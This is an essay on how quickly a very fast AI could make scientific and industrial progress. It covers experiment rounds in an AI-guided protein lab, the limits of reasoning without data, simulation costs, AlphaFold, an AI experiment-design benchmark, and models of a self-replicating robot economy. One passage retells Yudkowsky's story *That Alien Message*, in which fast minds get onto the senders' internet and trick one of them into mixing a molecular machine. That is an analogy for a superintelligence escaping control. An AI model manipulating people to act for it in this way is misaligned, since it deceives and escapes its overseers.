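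Six rounds took six months, or about 30 days each, but the last three took two months, or about 20 days each. The reaction itself usually took 20 hours, about 4% of a 20-day round, and up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. For a mind at s = 225, a 20-day round would last about 12 subjective years.

So something other than the biochemistry made the rounds long. Smith and colleagues describe much of the other work, though they do not give a full timetable. A single round could involve more than a hundred plates. Staff prepared the ingredients, loaded them by hand, and changed several stock solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately. They also had to find and buy more than 20 new ingredients that GPT-5 proposed. It suggested enzymes too, but no supplier sold most of them. Between the third and fourth rounds, the team switched to a different DNA template and improved the way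 it prepared the bacterial extract.

The robots greatly increased the number of tests but did much less to shorten each round. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that an autonomous laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens. Testing thousands of mixtures per round adds breadth, as running extra copies of a model in a data centre does. The depth of a chain of discoveries depends on the number of rounds, which was still six in half a year.

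GPT-5's contribution is also hard to determine. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when the model received internet access, data-analysis tools and a paper describing the previous record, along with the better DNA and extract. OpenAI notes that the experiments covered only one protein and one kind of cell-free system, and that people still had to improve the procedures and handle the ingredients. When the team tried one of the new mixtures on 12 other proteins, it detected nine.

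Better planning, more robots and a well-stocked storeroom could, it seems, shorten most of the delays in this laboratory. If each round had taken one day, the six rounds would have fitted into a week, about 30 times faster than they did. The 20-hour reaction would then limit the pace, though even that time is not entirely fixed, since the laboratory ran some plates for only six hours, shaking them as they reacted.

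## How much could be learned without new experiments

GPT-5 needed six rounds to make its protein cheaper. A better experimenter might have needed three, and one who could predict what every mixture would do would have needed none. Both would lower N, the number of rounds, by doing more serial thinking, which takes a very fast mind little calendar time. At s = 1,000,000, a mind that avoids one 20-day round saves time even if it thinks for 50,000 subjective years to do so. Whether any amount of thinking could replace the round depends on what the mind's existing data contain.

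### A message from the stars

Yudkowsky made the strongest claim for how much thought can learn without new experiments in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. Astronomers record the changes as binary digits and collect about 4.2 million of them, or half a megabyte, in a month and a half, after which the stars stop changing for ten years.

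The digits nearly repeat every 16,384 places, so people arrange them in a grid and look for laws that could have produced it. Two theories survive years of scrutiny. In one, the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes step by step under a fixed rule. When the second grid begins, its first 128 digits fit the five-dimensional theory and none of the leading automata. After the third grid, people have to make a major change to their proposed laws of motion, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

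The senders turn out to be slow and not very clever. In three of their days, which are half a billion years for the humans, humanity learns their psychology, gets onto their internet and tricks one of them into mixing the ingredients of a molecular machine. If the senders' days are as long as ours, the speedup is about 6 × 10^10, and the ten years between grids last five milliseconds for the senders.

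Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

Even in the story, thought alone is not enough. After ten years of work, a planet of geniuses still has two candidate theories, and it can choose between them only after receiving 128 new digits. Their N is about three, which is very small for a whole new physics but not zero.

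### The falling apple

The computational physicist titotal replied to the webcam claim at length in *could a superintelligence deduce* (2023). A video of falling apples shows them speeding up at the same rate, which fits Newton's law of gravity but also fits a camera in an accelerating spaceship, or a ground that pulls on everything equally. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times heavier than anything in the picture, and a reasoner who prefers simple theories would have little reason to suppose one exists.

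The video doesn't show the apples attracting each other, either. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal calculates a tenth of that, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder than they pull on each other. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the 1790s using a ball of about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts. Watching for longer would not replace this equipment, because after 2,000 frames of a falling apple, another frame adds almost no new information.

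On LessWrong, defenders of the claim answered that general relativity would fit into less than a kilobyte of computer code, while a picture holds megabytes, which is more than enough information to single out the theory. Others pointed out that the code would also have to describe a camera, a planet and an apple, and that many other short programs would produce the same video.

titotal seems right about the apple, though he takes Yudkowsky to mean that the machine would rate relativity as fairly likely, which is more than the story says. Little depends on the example in practice, since a real AI could read about relativity in an encyclopedia. The more useful point is that observations have to be of the right kind. A mind that has read every published paper still has only the measurements that somebody thought to make, with the instruments they had.

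### What Einstein knew before the eclipse

*Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* uses the history of relativity as a case study, which is better evidence than the apple. In May 1919, Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington's expeditions photographed stars near the eclipsed sun and found that its gravity had bent their light by about the angle Einstein predicted. The page says this test took eight years to arrive, and argues that the wait held up no real progress because the theory was already clearly correct.

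Einstein had a lot of existing knowledge to work from when he developed general relativity. Physicists had long known that all objects fall at the same rate, he had published special relativity in 1905, and Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers also knew that the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves by about 40 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity accounted for the difference with no adjustable numbers. Scientists tend to discount such a success because people can tailor a theory to results they already know, but a reasoner that trusted its own honesty could give the Mercury result full weight.

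The eight years presumably run from 1911, when Einstein first calculated how much the sun bends starlight. He got about 0.9 arcseconds, the same as Newton's theory gives if light falls like everything else. His complete theory of November 1915 doubled the figure to 1.75. Einstein corrected the error by reasoning, without any new measurement of starlight, which supports Yudkowsky. But anyone who had relied on his reasoning in 1911 would have been wrong by a factor of two. The eclipse provided the first data on a point where Newton's theory and Einstein's complete theory disagreed.

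One success chosen in hindsight cannot show how often such reasoning works. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was causing irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers found Neptune almost exactly where he predicted. He later explained Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet he called Vulcan, which does not exist. Histories of science give this failure less coverage than the success, but his reasoning was much the same both times, and astronomers needed telescope observations to find out which planet was real.

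*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) also starts from relativity. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that Einstein had too little data to infer the theory from patterns in it, so he must have reached it by abduction, the invention of a new explanation. Yudkowsky agrees with him on this. But Zahavy believes that large language models cannot make this step, although they could work out the consequences if given Einstein's assumptions.

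*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing this by giving an AI everything people knew before some breakthrough, and nothing later. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes early attempts. One researcher trained a model only on text from before 1900 and described to it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. Another team's model, with a 1930 cutoff, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, so later knowledge had evidently leaked into its training.

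In a third experiment, the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. The model came up with a different, wrong law of gravity for each planetary system. These failures are weak evidence about a superhuman mind, but they show that a system can fail to find a law even when it has ample data.

### What thought cannot settle

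Thinking can extract the information in data but cannot add any. Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses, makes this exact. For hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and data D,

P(H₁|D) / P(H₂|D) = [P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

The last fraction is the odds before the data. If both hypotheses give the data the same probability, the middle fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. A simpler hypothesis may deserve better starting odds, but studying D further won't improve them. Further thought can still reveal that two hypotheses give D different probabilities after all, as it did when Einstein worked out Mercury's orbit. Once we are certain they don't, only a new observation can change the odds between them.

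Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to how much can be learned from a given amount of data. In *That Alien Message*, he writes that one more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. He thinks people are wrong to assume that the limit must be close to what humans achieve.

Suppose a chemist has 64 equally likely explanations for why a catalyst fails. Testing them one at a time takes about 32 tests on average. A chemist who picks tests that each rule out half of the remaining explanations needs only six. No strategy using yes-or-no tests can need fewer on average.

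Real tests also make mistakes. If a test gives the right answer with probability p, it supplies at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, and the chemist needs six bits in total.

| Chance that a test is right | Information per test | Average tests needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 6 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 11 |
| 75% | 0.19 bits | 32 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 207 |
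| 50% | none | no number is enough |

Noise doesn't have to add rounds if the chemist can repeat a test in parallel. With 90% accuracy and one test per round, the chance of getting through six rounds without an error is 53%. Running five copies of each test and taking the majority result raises it to 95%. This works only if the errors are independent, because five copies that all touch the same contaminated rubber gasket will all give the same wrong result.

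A fast mind can lower N here by using what it already knows to cut the 64 explanations to, say, four before the first test, or by finding a measurement with more than two possible outcomes. An instrument that gave a different reading for each explanation would identify the right one in one round.

### Simulating matter

Simulation is the main substitute for experiments on matter. It adds no new information about the world, but it can work out what the known laws of physics imply, and a vast amount of that is still unknown. The Schrödinger equation, with small corrections, describes nearly all of chemistry. In principle, a mind with enough computing power could predict how a new material behaves without making a sample.

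The difficulty is the number of quantities to keep track of. If n particles can each point up or down, an ordinary description lists n directions, but a quantum state has a separate number for each of the 2^n combinations of directions. Fifty particles need about 10^15 numbers, and 300 need more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Electrons that can move need even more, because each has many possible positions. If each of the 28 electrons in one sodium atom and one chlorine atom can be at any point of a coarse three-dimensional grid, ten points wide in each direction, the state has 1,000^28 = 10^84 numbers.

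Faster computers barely help with the exact method. Each extra particle doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more particles.

Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, replaces the list of combinations with the density of electrons at each point. In its simpler forms, the computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons. These forms often get the band gap wrong by a factor of two. The band gap is the energy needed to free an electron to carry current, and it sets the colour of an LED. A method called GW usually comes within about ten per cent, but its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons. Suppose the simpler method takes one minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 minutes.

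| Electrons | Cheap method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A computer a million times faster would cut the 19,000 years to a week. It would not make the answer more accurate, though, and the designer of a new machine may not know whether a ten per cent error matters until somebody builds it.

A quantum computer could store the state of n particles that each have two possible states in n quantum bits, so it would not need a list of numbers whose length grows exponentially with n. The work needed to simulate many systems forward in time would also grow far more slowly. Some problems in chemistry would still be hard, because finding the state of lowest energy can take even a quantum computer exponential time in the worst case.

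Chaos would also still limit prediction. If an error in the starting conditions doubles every hour, measuring them a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 hours. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram makes the related point that some systems are "computationally irreducible", meaning that predicting what they will do takes about as much computation as the systems themselves perform. He thinks such systems are common in nature, but that science still works because even they have some predictable features.

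A simulation also requires facts about the particular thing being simulated, and somebody has to measure them. A calculation for pure silicon does not give the properties of a piece with unknown impurities, and nobody has a full list of the molecules in a particular living cell.

### Would a faster mind have a faster simulator?

Two commenters on LessWrong disagreed about how much faster simulations would become. One expected that any hardware able to run a human-level mind at a million times human speed would come with much faster simulations. This commenter added that even at a few hundred times human speed, an AI could spend subjective centuries improving simulation software. The other replied that simulations already run on supercomputers, that chips for running AI models would not help them, and that special-purpose chips would make them only about ten times faster.

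For slow molecular processes, an experiment is far quicker than a simulation that follows every atom. Anton, a machine that D. E. Shaw Research built in 2008 just to simulate molecules, ran about a hundred times faster than general-purpose computers of its day. But following every atom in a protein takes steps of about two femtoseconds, so simulating one second of its motion takes 5 × 10^14 steps, each of which depends on the last. At a microsecond per step, the simulation would last 16 years. Thinking faster would not change that unless the AI found a way to leave out most of the detail.

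The two also disagreed about data. The sceptic thought that an AI would have to build and correct prototypes, perhaps ten times over, because published papers leave too much uncertain. Laboratories describe their methods vaguely and often don't publish failures. The optimist conceded that the AI would need new measurements, but only to train its simulators, after which it could get most designs right the first time. It could also choose designs that are easy to predict, such as ones made of separate modules. The optimist suggested that the disagreement might come down to whether a few months of data could make a simulator good enough. Engineers do pick predictable designs where they can, but someone trying to cure a disease has to work with the human body, which wasn't designed to be easy to simulate.

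### AlphaFold

Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that results showing a problem is exponentially hard usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, while a practical solver can often settle for approximate answers to the cases that come up. The essay responds to the technologist Ramez Naam, who had pointed out that predicting how a protein folds can be exponentially hard. Protein folding once served as an example of a problem too complex for AI to solve quickly. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, is also notoriously hard in general, but by 2007 researchers had a route through 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the best possible.

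AlphaFold succeeded in a similar way. Google DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century, and it also compares each protein with related proteins in other species. It does not simulate how the atoms move as a protein folds. It has predicted about 200 million structures, more than a thousand for each one it was trained on.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that experimental methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to match one year of AlphaFold's output. That is 1,500 hours per protein structure, or nearly two million researchers working full time for the 80 years. The main public archive grows by only roughly 15,000 structures a year, and at that pace matching AlphaFold's 200 million would take about 13,000 years. Researchers would not have measured them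 all, however, because many are of little interest.

Most of this saving was in labour that laboratories could have done in parallel. But a biologist who needs one particular structure before planning the next experiment can save a round by looking it up in seconds, when measuring it could take months or years.

AlphaFold has two weaknesses as a precedent for doing without experiments. It needed half a century of measurements, and many fields have no comparable archive. It also leaves many questions about proteins unanswered. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it mainly gives a protein's final shape and does not explain why the protein folds that way. Laboratory methods can reveal more about the small molecules that attach to a protein, which often matter most for a drug. A designer who needs to know how fast an enzyme works, or whether it will poison the cell that makes it, usually still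 has to test it.

### Choosing better experiments

When experiments are unavoidable, a good thinker may need fewer of them. The best measurement of this comes from AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The models and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100 chip and ran one experiment at a time.

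At least two of the 24 experts tried each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, so a score that took the expert 40 hours of computing would take the model about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, although their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, regardless of computing time.

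Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking can replace experiments. They made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. At the rate of inner speech assumed earlier, 200,000 tokens is about 17 hours of thought. The model became 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect.

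In another test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. Guessing that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.61 on the study's scale, and because of random variation, even a perfect predictor would have an average error of at least 0.21. The models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by late 2030, and many experiments of this kind would then hardly be worth running.

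In the earlier example of 20 six-month rounds, a factor of 2.3 would cut ten years of experiments to a little over four. There are reasons to doubt that this factor carries over to physical science. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that could be scored quickly and reliably, usually in under ten minutes. When they hid the scoring method from two models, efficiency fell by about half, though that test had only four problems, so the drop could be chance. Computer experiments are also unusually easy to repeat. The strongest humans began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. In a laboratory, where results are often noisier, that habit could lead a researcher to pursue effects that aren't real.

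None of the 540 AI solutions that the study classified contained a wholly new idea, and neither did any of the experts' solutions. This result therefore shows little about how AI compares with people, but it means that the study measured skill at combining and adjusting known methods. The study did not test skill at choosing what to study, which is harder to score. Anthropic describes a test of that skill called TASTE, made of 92 pairs of safety research proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with its answers only about 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research that models proposed from the literature up to 2025 with what scientists published the next year. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. This is a harsh test, because an idea can be good even if nobody has published it.

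### Designs that work either way

Builders can sometimes skip an experiment because a single design would work under every remaining hypothesis. Bridge engineers do this when they size a beam to carry its load even if it is made of the weakest steel the supplier might deliver.

*Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* gives the example of GPS clocks, which shows that a design can sometimes allow for an untested prediction with little extra effort. Einstein's theories predict that a clock in a GPS orbit gains about 38 microseconds a day, the time light takes to travel 11 kilometres. An early test satellite, launched in 1977, carried a correction that its operators could switch on from the ground, so its clock could keep good time whether or not the prediction was right. This meant they didn't have to test the prediction before launch, though they still tested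 it in orbit by first running the clock uncorrected for about 20 days.

A device that has to work despite unknowns gets harder to build as the unknowns multiply. Ten separate yes-or-no questions need only ten switches. If the answers affect one another, so that each combination calls for a different machine, there are 1,024 machines to design. A fast mind could design them, but somebody would still have to fit them all into one device or build many devices.

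Controlling a system with feedback is often easier than predicting it. Gwern cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Some fighter aircraft are too unstable for a pilot to fly unaided. No computer could predict their path through a gust of wind, but a computer that measures their motion many times a second can correct each error while it is small. The designer has to know roughly how the aircraft responds to its controls. A fast mind could make the decisions quickly enough, but the sensors and motors would also have to act faster than the errors grow.

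Designers can't plan for possibilities they haven't thought of. If a project has five stages that depend on one another, and each stage's design covers 90% of what might be true, all five work at the first attempt only 59% of the time. Otherwise at least one stage fails, and finding out why takes another round of experiments.

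## How quickly the machinery could be built

Even a design that works at the first attempt still has to be built. After OpenAI finished designing its Jalapeño chip, it still depended on an existing factory to make it. A new kind of machine may need tools that nobody has built, and those tools may need other tools in turn.

All of this belongs to construction time, B, which has two parts. One is the time b that it takes to make a first working copy. The other is the time it takes to make enough copies, and it varies enormously with the goal. A few vials may be enough to test a drug, while a new power supply for the world needs vast amounts of equipment. If the equipment can make more of itself, then

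B = b + d log₂(M/M₀),

where M₀ is the amount of equipment at the start, M is the amount needed, and d is the doubling time. Because of the logarithm, the size of the goal matters less than one might expect. Growing a thousandfold takes ten doublings, and growing a millionfold takes only ten more.

| Doubling time | Thousandfold growth | Millionfold growth | Subjective years per doubling at s = 1,000,000 |
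|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 250 years | 500 years | 25 million |
| 1 year | 10 years | 20 years | 1 million |
| 16 days | 5 months | 11 months | 44,000 |
| 1 day | 10 days | 20 days | 2,700 |

The world's physical output now doubles every few decades, which is roughly the pace in the table's first row. A fast mind can shorten the doubling time, as in the lower rows, by designing machines that copy themselves sooner, but it cannot skip the doublings because each generation of machines has to exist before it can build the next.

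### An economy that makes its own workers

The most detailed estimates of d come from Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) examines how fast an economy could grow if robots and computers did all the work. He starts from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the country would need in 1950. His projection was within a couple of percentage points.

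Let x be the list of what each industry produces in a year. If households consume nothing, all of it has three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Ax is the materials and energy that industries use up, Dx is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and gKx is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest g that such an economy can sustain. Suppose there is a single industry, whose machines produce goods equal to their own value each year. If 40% of those goods go into materials and 10% into repairs, the remaining half becomes new machines, so g is 0.5 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by g, or about 17 months.

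The real tables have about 400 industries. Binder replaces their workers with robots that cost $30,000 each and with computers in data centres. At $30 an hour, a robot that works around the clock does $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in about six weeks.

| What the calculation includes | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, factories running day and night | 0.85 | 10 months |
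| Robots and computers at their estimated cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| The same, with costlier mining and construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Robots at cost, without equipment that only people need | 1.15 | 7 months |
| The same, with construction delays | 0.88 | 9 months |

The rate of 1.15 comes from removing things a robot workforce would not need, such as offices and drivers' cabs. If robots and computing were ten times more expensive, the rate of 0.79 would fall to 0.46, and the economy would still double in a year and a half.

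*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) attributes the gap between these rates and today's to the fact that nobody can manufacture human workers. Extra factories would stand empty, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. An economy that could build its workers would have a reason to reinvest much more. If it reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months.

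These calculations use the production methods of 2017, which suit expensive workers and cheap loans. In a later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also lets each industry choose older methods. A steel mill from 1947 needed far more workers than a modern one but less machinery for each tonne of steel, so it would suit an economy with plenty of robots. With this and several other changes, he puts the maximum growth rate at 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He is less sure about some of these changes, such as how far cheap, short-lived machines could replace durable ones.

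Delays matter more as growth speeds up. If equipment produces new equipment at a rate k, but each new piece takes a time L to install, then the growth rate satisfies

g = k e^(−gL).

With k = 2 a year and L = 6 months, the economy doubles in about seven months. If the equipment were ten times more productive, the economy would double in about ten weeks, or in under two weeks if there were no delay. So an AI that invented much better machines would also have to find faster ways to install them.

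### A power supply that copies itself in two weeks

Binder expects electricity generation to grow more slowly than other industries, because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. The energy payback time limits its growth. This is the time a power source takes to produce the energy that went into making it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces ten megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all of that energy went into making more panels, the growth rate could not exceed one divided by the payback time, so the number of panels would take at least ln 2 × 10 days, or about seven days, to double.

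Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. If the automated economy ran on these panels instead of fossil fuels, its maximum growth rate would fall from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, a doubling time of 17 months.

But most of a panel's mass helps it survive 25 years outdoors. An economy that doubles every few months can use panels that last one year, and Binder designs a minimal solar power system around such panels. They resemble the plastic sheeting that farmers lay over soil, and robots unroll them on the ground and staple them down. Each panel contains two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a class of crystals. Each layer is half a micrometre thick, and the whole panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Iron-air batteries, which store energy by turning iron ore into iron, supply power at night. Overhead lines carry the electricity 1,000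 kilometres.

Each watt of average output takes 0.9 megajoules to build, which is the energy it produces in 10.4 days. Nearly two-thirds of that energy goes into cables, power converters and the long transmission line. If factories used the power where the panels made it, the system would produce the energy needed to build it in 4.3 days.

Someone also has to build the factories, and this costs more when growth is fast. A one-year-old smelter has spread the energy of its construction over a year of metal, while a two-week-old smelter has made very little metal so far. In an economy that grows quickly, most smelters are new. Binder estimates the equipment behind 36 processes and obtains

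10.4g + 154g² = 1,

with g measured per day. The first term is the energy in the power system itself, and the second is the energy in the factories. The solution is 0.054 a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. The delays of making materials and building the factories raise this to about 16 days. For a mind at s = 1,000,000, one such doubling would last about 44,000 subjective years. At the speedup of 225 estimated for OpenAI's fast service, it would last ten.

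The 16 days are the shortest doubling time that the energy supply would permit, and some other industry could be slower. Even for energy, the figure depends on technology that nobody has used on this scale. Manufacturers do not yet mass-produce panels with two perovskite layers. The batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but experiments have shown it working for only hundreds of hours. The calculation also assumes plenty of robots, and factories close enough together that transport takes almost no time. Binder had an AI model estimate the lightest factory that could do each job, so the estimates are not based on factories that anyone has run. When he used the amount of equipment in today's factories instead, the 13 days became 32. So if the panels and batteries work, energy equipment could double in weeks even with a large error in the factory estimates.

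The perovskite contains caesium and iodine, and known reserves of these elements would run out at about 100 terawatts of capacity. Starting from roughly 18 terawatts, today's world power use, the industry would reach that level in two and a half doublings, or 40 days. Seawater could supply more iodine, and other designs might avoid caesium. After about four and a half months, the panels would cover all the land on Earth. An industry could therefore grow this fast only briefly, and its owners would have to put further panels somewhere other than on land.

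The largest omission is complex machinery. Binder did not work out from first principles how fast factories could copy vehicles, robots or computer chips, and he accepts that these could limit growth more than energy does. In the comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that the most advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, because their supply chain is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the equipment the economy needs, so it could afford to build extra capacity early. The reader was not persuaded that money would shorten the wait, and thought chips might become the limit after the fourth doubling, if not the first. Neither had analysed the chip industry in detail. The objection seems serious, because an average over 400 industries could easily obscure a bottleneck in one machine that only a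 few specialists know how to make.

### Starting from today's factories

A new industry cannot start at its maximum growth rate, because existing factories have to build its first generation of machines. Today's economy is full of homes, shops and hospitals, and produces relatively few of the machine tools needed to make more machine tools.

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the change by keeping consumption at its present level, so that nobody gets poorer, and finding the quickest way to redirect everything else. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the starting amounts are small. Energy output would take 2.4 years to double if factories ran day and night and new equipment worked as soon as it was built, or about four years with realistic construction delays.

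If people save half of the economy's output and new equipment takes six months to start working, the first doubling of energy takes 4.3 years and the second takes only another 2.3 years. By then, much of the economy consists of industries that build other industries. Taking apart existing buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and a house contains little that a factory needs.

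Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews and better planning could cut this to three to six months. Even then, an AI that finished designing the thin solar system tomorrow would have to order its first perovskite equipment from companies that make other things. It would take years of preparation to reach the 16-day doubling time, which assumes an industry that already has its own mines, smelters and robots.

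Those years count from full automation. If an economy had already built many robots and power stations before a superhuman AI arrived, the AI would have a head start. The current boom in data centres may help a little, though it mostly adds computing power, not the capacity to make physical goods such as steel.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

The research organisation Forethought expects growth to speed up as the technology changes. Its paper *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a first stage that needs no robots, in which AI systems watch people work through cameras and microphones, tell them what to do next, and coordinate whole factories. Forethought estimates that individual workers could become about twice as productive and their firms three times as productive. Office workers moving to manual jobs could double output again. Together these changes would raise physical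 output about tenfold.

That gain happens only once, since people can only work so fast. In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. Forethought uses two methods to estimate an initial doubling time of about a year. The first starts from US manufacturers, which add about half the value of their equipment each year. This suggests a doubling in two years, which better management by AI could shorten. The second starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens the five months to allow for the cost of building new factories quickly, then shortens the result somewhat because AI would also replace the engineers and managers.

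This agrees with Binder's result, but the two are not independent. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and both results rely on US government figures.

Experience also tends to make products cheaper. From the record of other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings. The first three then take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the series

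3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …)

adds up to six years. This has the same shape as Yudkowsky's series of ever faster computers, and it fails in the same way when the doublings become shorter than any factory could manage. Until then, it gives a doubling time of about three weeks after roughly six years and 12 to 15 doublings. But there would be thousands of times as many robots by that point, so the estimate assumes that they keep improving over a much larger range than most industries have ever covered.

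Forethought's third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things and the stock of machines doubles in days or weeks. Small machines have more surface area relative to their mass, so they can take in materials faster, and their parts move shorter distances. An engineer who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a self-copying machine shop could double in about five weeks if everything in it were a fifth of its normal size. The small shop could later build full-sized machines. Some processes, such as heating things in ovens, do not scale so simply.

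Binder thinks nanotechnology would still be subject to the limits on energy. Batteries made by nanomachines would depend on the strength of chemical bonds, and long power lines would need metal, so a system that stored power and sent it across a country would take weeks to double. If the machines did everything locally, he cannot rule out a doubling time of several days.

### Bacteria, duckweed and rats

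Forethought bases its estimate for the third stage on biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Bacteria such as *E. coli* double much faster, but Forethought considers animals with brains a better guide to machines that must do complicated work. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* similarly suggests that, since some complex organisms copy themselves in days, a few months could be a conservative estimate for how long an economy would take to copy itself.

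The comparison does refute the objection that physics forbids complicated machines from copying themselves within weeks, because rats do it.

The rat example is much weaker evidence about industry, because a rat's food already contains proteins and fats, and the six-week figure leaves out the farmland that grew the grain. An automated economy would have to make its own equivalent of food from rock, air and sunlight, and then turn it into thousands of different machines, whereas a rat only has to make another rat.

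Plants are a fairer comparison, since they build themselves from simple ingredients. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* used duckweed, a tiny floating plant, to argue that the energy payback time of solar power could fall from a year to a day or two. Binder's figures partly support this, since his panels alone would generate the energy used to make them in little more than a day. The batteries, cables and factories, which duckweed doesn't have, raise the payback time of the whole system to two weeks. Binder notes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours but cannot generate electricity or send energy over long distances.

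Knowing that something can exist is also different from knowing how to make it. Evolution took billions of years of trial and error to produce a fruit fly, and biologists who can watch one grow still cannot build one from chemicals. Fast organisms therefore suggest that a very low d may eventually be possible, but they provide little evidence about how much design work and how many experiments that would take.

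### Permits, customers and competitors

The discussion so far leaves out the time people take to approve a factory, agree to live near it or reorganise their work around what it makes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these steps set the pace. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they divide technological change into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. A laboratory invents a method, companies turn it into products, people choose to use them, and then organisations and laws change to fit. Later steps depend on earlier ones, and experience from real use feeds back into research, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades.

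In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan reports that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. He compares AI with the electrification of factories. Early on, owners often replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when each machine had its own small motor and engineers could rearrange the whole building. Another example he gives is self-driving cars, which took decades because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill people.

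The same reasoning would apply to a self-copying factory. Inspectors would want to know whether it was safe, neighbours might refuse to have it nearby, and its owners would need land, water and a connection to the electricity grid. Binder's fastest scenarios include no time for any of this. If permits for a new kind of plant took three years, the delay would be as long as 68 doubling times of 16 days.

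Binder replies that slow adoption would only postpone an industrial explosion. He considers a few years of delay negligible because nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether the explosion will happen at all, but those few years could be most of the time between the arrival of a superhuman AI and the development of hard technologies.

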